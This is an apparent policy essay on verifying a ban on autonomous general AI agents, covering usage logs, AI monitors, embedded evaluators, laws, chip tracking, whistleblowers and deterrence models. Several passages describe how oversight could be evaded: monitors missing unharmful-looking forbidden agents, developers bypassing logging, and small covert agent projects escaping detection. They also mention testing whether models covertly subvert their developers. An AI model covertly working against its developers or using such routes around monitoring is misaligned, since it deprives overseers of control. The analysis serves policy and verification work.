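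Even a complete log is too long for people to read. If inspectors chose 300 sessions at random and found no forbidden ones, the formula from the capability tests would give an upper bound of 1% on the forbidden share. With 30,000 agents running at once, up to 300 could still be forbidden. To lower that limit to three agents, inspectors would have to check 30,000 sessions and find none forbidden. At 20 minutes a session, this would take a team of six about ten months.

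Anthropic has AI systems do most of this reading. One system screens every action on the company's main platform before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. A verifier could use similar software to search for unattended work, but would first have to test it on planted examples, since Anthropic built these monitors to find harmful behaviour. A forbidden agent that improves a training program might do nothing that looks harmful.

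The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack also had to rely on AI. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

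Inspectors should also interview staff, who may know about a cluster or project missing from the logs. Questions of fact, such as which systems an engineer used last week and who approved the work, would probably be more useful than questions about general impressions. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Faster work on individual tasks also doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same factor.

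Inspectors might also compare a company's output with the size of its staff. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. If a developer claimed to have stopped using agents but kept producing code and experiments at the same rate, inspectors would have reason to question the claim. The comparison couldn't prove a violation, because engineers can also produce a great deal of code with a permitted assistant.

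### Embedded evaluators

An inspector who visits once a quarter can't do most of this. Today, the closest thing to permanent inspection is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use. It also points out that safety depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

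On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should assess it. In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes security specialist Jacob Krell as saying that a team of six can't audit a leading AI company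 and will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research began before these commitments and was separate from them, but it is the best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve. METR saw data on training, computing and unreleased models and interviewed staff, which allowed it to correct the impression that Anthropic's public report had given. However, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

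A government verifier could see the full evidence in private, which would solve part of this problem. A rival state would have to trust the other country's evaluators or send its own, and sending its own would raise the secrecy problem again.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the terms that Mother Jones and Mowshowitz (2026) describe in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

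| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, including during internal use | OpenAI selects the models, data and staff, and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
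| Transluce (six weeks) | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

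For a tool-only rule, the restrictions on conversations may matter most. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms could work for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but an employee who knew about a hidden agent project couldn't tell Apollo about it without the employer knowing.

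Staff already have some reason to be nervous about talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report, says that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A law would probably need to guarantee private interviews as well as protect whistleblowers.

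None of OpenAI's four assessors is checking whether the company runs autonomous general agents, since it openly runs agents and no law forbids them. Apollo comes closest, because one of the four claims it will test is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. To test that claim properly, Apollo has to find out where the models ran and whether the monitors saw everything, which a verifier of a tool-only rule would also need to know. Once it had the logs, the verifier might even have the easier job, because measuring how long an agent worked unsupervised is simpler than judging whether it was deceiving anyone.

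### What laws require and what the White House accord leaves voluntary

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use directly. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their most powerful models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, by default every three months, and normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

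The European Union's AI Act is weaker on this point, because most of its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market or into service. It exempts research and development before then, so a model that a company used only for its own research could fall outside most of the Act.

Two bills in Congress would add federal duties. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to describe how they decide to use a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend reporting to models that a company never releases, including any that demonstrated, without prompting, the ability to substantially speed up AI research. Fist and colleagues find that companies currently do not have to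 disclose the vast majority of information about how they automate their research.

These laws and bills mostly rely on developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could honestly conclude that its 30,000 agents pose little risk and comply in full, even though a tool-only rule would forbid many of them. To make such a rule enforceable, legislators would have to require developers to report facts that inspectors can check, such as a register of internal models, the number of agents, and the longest time any agent worked between human approvals.

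The White House accord of 29 September recommends something closer to an audit but does not require it. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page text stating that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, notes that nobody can falsify a promise in those words. The companies firmly commit only to regular meetings on standards. Each company can still decide whom to admit, what to show them and when to end the arrangement, so a developer could hide an agent project from its evaluators without breaking the accord.

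## How covert agent development could be discovered

Logs, embedded evaluators and chip accounts all require the verifier to know where to look, but a developer or a state could build agents in a project that it never declares. The verifier would then depend on evidence from outside the project, such as purchases, electricity use and internet traffic, or on someone who knows about the project and reports it.

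*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

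### Traces at each stage

The timings below are rough judgements, since nobody has yet had to search for a covert agent project.

| Trace | Who could see it | How early | Innocent activity that looks the same | Does it point to agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Chipmakers, distributors, customs officers, banks | Months before training | Any large computing project | No |
| Power and cooling | Electricity companies, satellite analysts | During construction | Other data centres, factories, cryptocurrency mines | No |
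| Training environments and sandboxes | Firms that sell environments, cloud companies | Weeks or months before training | Software testing, safety tests | Yes, if the tasks are long and varied |
| Hiring | Recruiters, former colleagues, rival firms | Months before training | Permitted AI research | Only if the job is to build or train agents |
| Training | The project's staff | During the run | Training a tool | Only if someone sees the files or describes them |
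| Tests on live systems | Website owners, security firms | Once the agent partly works | Ordinary bots, human hackers, narrow agents | Often |
| Results that known tools could not produce | Competitors, scientists, outside testers | After the agent works | A better method, or more staff than outsiders realise | Weakly |

The equipment most specific to agents, the servers that run their sandboxes, is also some of the easiest to hide. DeepSeek starts three million sandboxes a day on roughly 160 servers, so a project with a hundredth of that demand would need about two servers, which it could rent under another company's name. Sellers of training environments could report unusual orders, as banks report suspicious payments, but a project could avoid being reported by writing its own environments.

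Outsiders sometimes notice what an agent is doing before its owner does, as Hugging Face did in July. However, the victim of an attack may not be able to tell who launched it, and a careful project would test its agents on copies of websites, where outsiders would not see them.

Scher suggests that outside testers look for models that improve faster than the permitted chips and methods could explain. The testers would need access to the models. Researchers can't yet predict precisely how much a given amount of computing will improve a model, so an unexpected jump would be reason to investigate a developer but not enough to accuse it. Baker and colleagues add that the economic, scientific or military effects of a secret system might become visible only after it had caused harm, especially if its owner used it only for AI research.

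### Following chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips from the few factories that make them to searching for secret data centres, partly because they think a state could hide the buildings. If developers can train one model across many sites, a state could replace a site of 100,000 H100 chips with 20 sites of 5,000. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A government could afford to split the training this way even if it made the run 30% more expensive.

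They also argue that chips are closer than buildings to what an AI agreement regulates. More than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to computing other than AI, so inspectors searching for buildings would enter many irrelevant sites, including some that run governments' classified networks.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyses how a data centre's appearance changes with its size, and uses this analysis to support the claim that a state could hide data centres.

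| Size in H100s or equivalent | Approximate power | What a satellite image shows | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a fairly small building | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Commercial buildings of all kinds |

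In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. With the same limit, satellite monitoring might miss each of Scher and Thiergart's 20 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

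Some people have suggested that a state could hide a data centre under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that underground or disguised sites on land are more likely. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable under the sea even for 100,000 H100s, but maintenance would not. Engineers often have to unplug or clean a part by hand. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Laying the power cables could also reveal the site, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can do it, and observers can track them.

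### What smuggling shows about chip tracking

Recent smuggling cases are less encouraging for chip tracking. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men over exports to China. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* says the men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers in genuine boxes after shipping the real ones.

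At $30,000 a chip, $510 million would buy at most 17,000 H100s. A covert agent project might need far fewer. By the earlier estimate, 128 H100s could reach the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 23 days, and they would cost less than 1% of the sum the men allegedly diverted.

Investigations also take time. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes a smaller operation that reportedly began in 2023 and led to charges in November 2025. Investigators may have known about it earlier, but the gap between the start and the charges was long enough for someone to train an agent with the chips. In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In December, EconoTimes'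 *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* described front companies, relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia.

All these cases tested export controls that rely heavily on paperwork and occasional audits. A treaty could require each chip to be tracked individually, which would make dummy servers less useful. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by answering signed messages from servers in known places. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from somewhere else.

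Many chips are already in use without any such feature. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would still leave about 300,000 missing.

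Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent much of their computing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not identify the user. A covert project could rent chips through a front company, or use unaccounted-for chip time at a declared site, without moving any chip from its registered location.

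Distributed training is another reason not to rely on searching for buildings, but it also makes chip tracking harder. The evidence that it works at large scale is still mixed and rests mainly on simulations like Rahman's. Reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute across sites. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on chips that contributors supplied from around the world, although the model was only modestly better than the one it started from. An agent project that begins with existing weights might need only a few scattered clusters, and a verifier would have to track almost every chip to find them.

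Research into new methods can require even less computing power. Scher cites a finding that developing about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Developers who want to use a new method on a large model may still need a declared cluster, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

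People who work on a covert project are probably the verifier's best source, because they can explain what the chips are for. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what AI companies do. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well a whistleblower programme would work against a small, loyal team.

One proposal is to show employees some of the claims their employer makes to the verifier, so that they know when a claim is false. Verifiers would also meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to suppress reports. Scher suggests adding money and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial violations 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

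**Illustration:** suppose each insider has a 2% chance of reporting the project in any year, and each decides independently. With *n* insiders, the chance of at least one report in a year is

*1 − 0.98ⁿ.*

If each insider independently had a 2% chance per year of exposing a secret project, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 64% with 50 insiders and about 10% with five. Over three years, it would be about 95% and 26%. Published papers credit 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, so a secret project with a normal staff would seem very likely to leak.

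However, insiders probably don't decide independently whether to report. A project's managers choose people they trust, and the same threats or patriotism may keep all of them quiet. Suppose that nobody would ever report in half of all projects, while each insider in the other half has a 4% chance of reporting each year. The average is still 2%, but the chance of exposing a 50-person project in a year falls from 64% to about 44%. The Soviet biological programme stayed secret for years despite its enormous staff. Even if an insider does report, exposure depends on the report reaching someone who believes it.

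AI agents could reduce the number of insiders. If agents took over the work of nine out of ten engineers, a team of 50 would become a team of five, and the yearly chance that an insider reports the project would fall from 64% to 10%. A developer that breaks a tool-only rule is especially likely to have such agents. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also mention that AI engineers could be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another potential witness.

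Interviews might help when nobody volunteers information. An inspector could ask five engineers separately what they worked on in March, who assigned the work and which machines they used, then compare the answers. Baker and colleagues think that employees may struggle to lie consistently, but that it is unclear how reliable interviews would be. Lie detectors are a poor remedy because, as Scher notes, scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. However, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work on site, question staff and search company data could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That may be true at a declared company, but inspectors can't interview people they don't know about.

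Intelligence agencies can look for covert agent development without the other state's permission. They can intercept messages, recruit sources, follow payments for chip rentals, and notice when specialists disappear from public work. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officers pose as a covert project and see who offers to join it or sell it chips. But Baker and colleagues point out that other countries would find the results hard to check. In an agreement between the United States and China, smaller states might have to trust each power to watch the other.

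AI may make human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood analysts with false information, and may make electronic communication less secure. But it also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources.

### Legal protection for AI workers

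Current law protects some of the people who could expose a covert agent project. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. But the Act protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training environments, or a contractor who installs servers, might not qualify.

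A California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation, so it would become more useful for exposing covert agent development if the law required developers to build only tools. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect AI workers nationwide, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

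None of these laws would help someone inside another country's secret programme much. That person would need a safe way to contact the verifier and probably a way to leave the country.

### How nuclear inspectors combined weak signs

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked the nuclear material that countries declared. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing wrong with the declared material, but Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium, partly at the same complex. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, with help from a defector and American intelligence. The agency then began looking for undeclared activity by combining samples, satellite images and information from governments.

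North Korea soon tested this approach. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. The agency's chemists found signs of several operations in their samples, but couldn't tell from them how much plutonium North Korea had made. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste, but not what was inside them. Together, the samples and images gave the agency enough evidence to request a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

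An AI verifier could combine evidence in the same way. Suppose that only one in 1,000 companies like the one under suspicion runs a covert agent project. The company has bought 300 chips that appear in no register, three agent specialists have joined it without any public explanation, and a cloud firm reports that it rents an unusual number of sandboxes. If each sign is ten times as likely when there is a covert project, and the signs are independent, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to

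*1,000 to 999,*

or about 50%. None of the signs would justify a search alone, but together they might. If one innocent project explained all three, such as a new product for testing software, the true probability would be much lower.

Inspectors would have to arrive quickly, because a project can copy its weights elsewhere and delete its records within hours, whereas traces of nuclear material can last for years. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state and gives that state no right to refuse, but no state has ever requested one. The inspection agency may also depend on governments to tell it where to go. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

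### Which projects would probably be found

A state that secretly trained a new leading model and then turned it into an agent would probably be discovered, perhaps before the training finished. The project would need tens of thousands of chips, a lot of power or many separate sites, and normally hundreds of staff. Intelligence agencies would have several chances to notice it, but without a source inside the project they might not be able to prove that the model was an agent.

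A company that hid an agent project among its permitted work would have a fair chance of being caught if dozens of employees knew about the project and could talk to the verifier safely. Chip tracking would help little, because the chips would be at a declared site. An employee, or a mismatch between the company's logs and its declaration, would be most likely to expose the project.

A team of five with published or stolen model weights, 100 chips and its own training environments would probably escape notice until someone talked or its agents did something conspicuous on other people's systems. If the agents worked only on the team's own research, outsiders might never notice them. How dangerous such a team could become depends mainly on its base model, so securing the weights of the strongest models may reduce the danger more than searching for the team would.

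## How much detection would be enough

A small, disciplined project could probably evade every detection method described so far. People who take the fourth view of verification accept this, but argue that a tool-only rule can still hold if the verifier would find significant violations in time to respond and the likely penalty makes cheating not worth the risk. Arms controllers call this standard "adequate verification", and American officials began arguing about it half a century ago.

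### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Each side already had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little.

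The Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would pay a political price for ignoring such violations. They therefore asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* went further, arguing that the older approach had failed to deter the Soviets and that their violations were often militarily significant.

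In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defined effective verification during the Senate's 1988 debate on the INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles. He said the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and keep the other side from benefiting (quoted in Hafemeister, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that it could. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

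The INF Treaty shows why the military significance of a violation matters. American officials listed six clear Soviet violations, such as leaving two missiles at a base after they should have been removed and refusing for ten days to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate, considered none of them militarily significant, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles. But 72 undeclared missiles of a banned type were in Eastern Europe, and the United States learned of them only in 1990, when East Germany announced it was scrapping its share.

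Other critics thought the standard was too political. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote that arguments about verification are often really disagreements about whether to have arms control at all. Three administrations had reported good Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements of the 1970s, and the Reagan administration rejected those reports on the same evidence. In 1987 an American committee split three to three on whether Soviet nuclear tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Reagan decided that they probably had, but his successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site.

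Krass still concluded that the only workable standard was to detect significant violations in time to respond. He thought that treating every breach as equally important would raise more suspicions than the treaty could survive.

In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010), a former official in charge of treaty verification, criticised the treaty for leaving Russia so much freedom that it hardly needed to cheat. She expected few Russian violations for that reason. A tool-only rule could have the same flaw. If legislators defined autonomous general agents narrowly enough, every developer would comply and little would change.

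### The basic condition

Suppose a developer gains *G* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *L* if the verifier catches it, both compared with obeying the rule. If the verifier catches it with probability *p*, the developer's expected gain is

*(1 − p)G − pL.*

Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means

*p ≥ G / (G + L).*

If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the verifier needs a 90% chance. The same detection system can therefore deter some violators but not others.

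The condition assumes that somebody always responds to a detected violation. If governments impose the penalty only half the time, a verifier that needed a 20% chance of detection now needs 40%. If they respond less than a fifth of the time, even perfect detection won't deter this violator. The Congressional Research Service notes that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet cheating, because it lacked either the military means or the political will.

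False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the benefit of obeying. If an honest developer has a probability *f* of receiving the same penalty by mistake, the condition becomes

*p ≥ (G + fL) / (G + L).*

If the penalty for a violation is four times the gain, the verifier needs a 20% chance of catching a real violation to deter it. A 10% chance of falsely accusing a compliant developer raises the required chance to 28%.

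Several weak methods can add up to a fairly strong one. If chip tracking, usage logs and insiders each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one does is

*1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.*

If the chance of detection is 66%, a penalty of about half the gain would deter a violation. But that figure applies only to a violation that all three methods could expose, and a violator can look for one that avoids most of them. A developer might run its agents on registered chips, which chip tracking would not flag, and bypass the logging software, so that only insiders could expose the project. If the chance that they do so is 30%, the penalty has to be at least 2.3 times the gain. If the project employs only five people and the chance of a leak falls to 10%, the penalty has to be nine times the gain.

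The verifier would therefore do best to strengthen whatever covers the easiest route, or to make that route slower and more expensive.

### Time to respond

Detection also has to come before the violator has secured its gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds this into a model of two countries that agree to limit AI. A country that secretly breaks the agreement needs some time, *w*, to achieve a breakthrough. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate *m*, the chance of catching the country in time is

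*1 − e⁻ᵐʷ.*

In the paper's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter, which corresponds to monitors taking an average of 31 months to find a violation. Together, these figures imply that the violator needs about a year. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the monitors would have to find a violation in about five months on average.

Faster monitoring may also cost a country more than it gains from the agreement, in which case it wouldn't sign. Even when the condition holds, the model has another stable outcome in which both countries race.

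A violator can turn a tool into an agent in much less than a year. If it needed three months and the monitoring stayed the same, the chance of catching it in time would fall from 32% to about 9%. If it needed a week, the chance would be less than 1%, and restoring it to 32% would require monitors to find violations in about 18 days on average. The times below are rough judgements based on the evidence about training and scaffolds.

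| Violation | Time needed to get a working agent | What a response could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new leading model, then making it an agent | Many months | Most of the gain, if it comes before training ends |
| Further training of an existing model | Days to months | Continued training and use, but perhaps not copies of the weights |
| Putting an existing model in a scaffold | Hours to weeks | Continued use at known sites |

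Turning a working agent into a lasting advantage takes time, possibly months of use. A verifier that missed the training could therefore still respond in time if it could find where the agent was running.

Nitze's standard, which requires a response that takes away the benefit of a violation, is harder to meet for agents than for missiles. Inspectors can watch the owner of a banned missile destroy it, but they can't be sure that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Running many copies requires chips, so governments could limit the damage by shutting down clusters. But researchers would still know any better training method the agents had discovered.

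### Whether the gain would be decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the main reasons to expect a very large *G*. They argue that a state that controlled recursive self-improvement might develop weapons that could find submarines or disable a rival's nuclear forces, and that its lead might last for years or indefinitely.

If they are right, no realistic detection rate would deter a state that expected to succeed. Deterring a violation whose gain is worth 99 times the penalty requires 99% detection. The violator might also become strong enough to ignore the penalty, and then threatening a larger one would not help. Daley argued in War on the Rocks that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have no reason to accept monitoring.

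The advantage might instead grow gradually. Suppose agents double the speed of research. This is roughly METR's central estimate for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, though other causes contributed to it. A developer that used agents secretly for six months would do a year's work and get six months ahead. A government that discovered this could order the developer to stop for six months while its competitors caught up.

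The answer depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing. If research ran at twice the normal speed for six months, four times for the next six and eight times for the six after that, the developer would do seven years' work in 18 months. A six-month suspension would offset little of that gain. Nobody has shown that agents can sustain such acceleration or ruled it out.

Rival states can also limit a violator's advantage by resuming their own work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the less a defector improves its chance of winning the race. Under a tool-only rule, rivals would still have powerful models and could quickly turn them into agents, just as a violator could, but doing so would end the rule.

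A violation may be dangerous for the violator too. Suppose success would be worth 10 to a state, losing control of its agents would cost it 50, and its leaders put the risk of losing control at 10%. Their expected gain is

*0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.*

With a penalty of 10, the detection rate needed to deter them falls from 50% to about 29%. At a risk of about 17%, they would expect to gain nothing even without monitoring. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, and that states could trust each other partly because they recognise their rivals are rational, with verification supporting that trust.

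This argument persuades only leaders who believe the danger is real. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. As The Foreign Service Journal (2009) pointed out about nuclear violators, outsiders have to convince a state that cheating will do it more harm than good, but they don't know how the state weighs the two.

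A company that uses agents to improve its products seems more likely to gain from them gradually, so moderate detection could deter many companies. A gradual gain is much less certain for a state that wants agents to do AI research, and a verifier would have to plan for leaders who believe the gain would be decisive, even if they are wrong.

### From an ambiguous finding to a penalty

Most findings would be ambiguous. For example, a log might contain a long chain of calls with no recorded approval either because someone was running an agent or because the approval system had failed. Baker and colleagues suggest several responses, roughly in order of increasing severity. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to a tool-only rule.

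| Reaction | Example |
|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | The developer explains the missing approvals |
| Investigate one area | Inspectors sample more logs from that team and interview its engineers |
| Demand more intrusive access | Inspectors read the training files themselves instead of receiving only a program's verdict |
| Order a precautionary pause | The developer switches off the suspect cluster during the investigation |
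| Impose a partial penalty | The developer loses part of its chip allowance |

The cost of an investigation gives developers a reason to keep good records. Some small breaches are too ambiguous for a full penalty, but partial penalties can deter a developer from combining many of them into a serious violation. A pause would stop any violation on the declared cluster but could be very expensive for an innocent company that serves millions of customers.

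Challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand quick access to a site, would help when they suspect an undeclared site. Krass thought that no state would knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. A guilty state would therefore probably refuse or delay, so the treaty has to specify what happens then. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation when the inspected party won't cooperate, or making the refusal itself a breach. But an innocent state might also refuse, to protect military secrets at the site, and it would then be presumed guilty.

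Someone also has to decide what the evidence means. UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains that American-Soviet treaties created commissions where the two sides could discuss compliance, but no independent judge, so each government reached its own conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that international bodies, which might seem fairer, have tended to lag behind the United States in collecting evidence. If they depended on American intelligence, China would have reason to doubt their verdict.

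The INF Treaty shows how little detection may achieve without an agreed remedy. Regular inspections ended in 2001, and the United States noticed a new Russian missile programme some time after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that American officials raised the matter repeatedly from 2013, that Russia denied it, and that the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission in 2016. Russia deployed the missile anyway, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. An AI violator that kept using its agents for six years after first being confronted could gain a great deal.

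In the agreement Daley imagines, the parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. This would save time and make the penalty more credible. The parties would still have to agree on the facts, and a government might hesitate to impose sanctions that would damage its own economy.

Penalties are easier to impose on companies. A government can fine a developer, withdraw its licence, confiscate its chips and prosecute its executives. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If a violation would bring in $20 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine would have to be at least $80 billion to deter it, which would bankrupt many companies. Fines are even less of a deterrent to a company that already expects to fail.

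Personal penalties may therefore work better, since executives fear prison and usually receive only part of the company's gain. But a criminal conviction normally requires strong proof. States can act on weaker evidence when judging one another, and the CIA's *SALT II* says that suspecting a violation didn't require evidence beyond a reasonable doubt. A government could suspend a developer's licence on moderate evidence and keep prison for cases it can prove in court.

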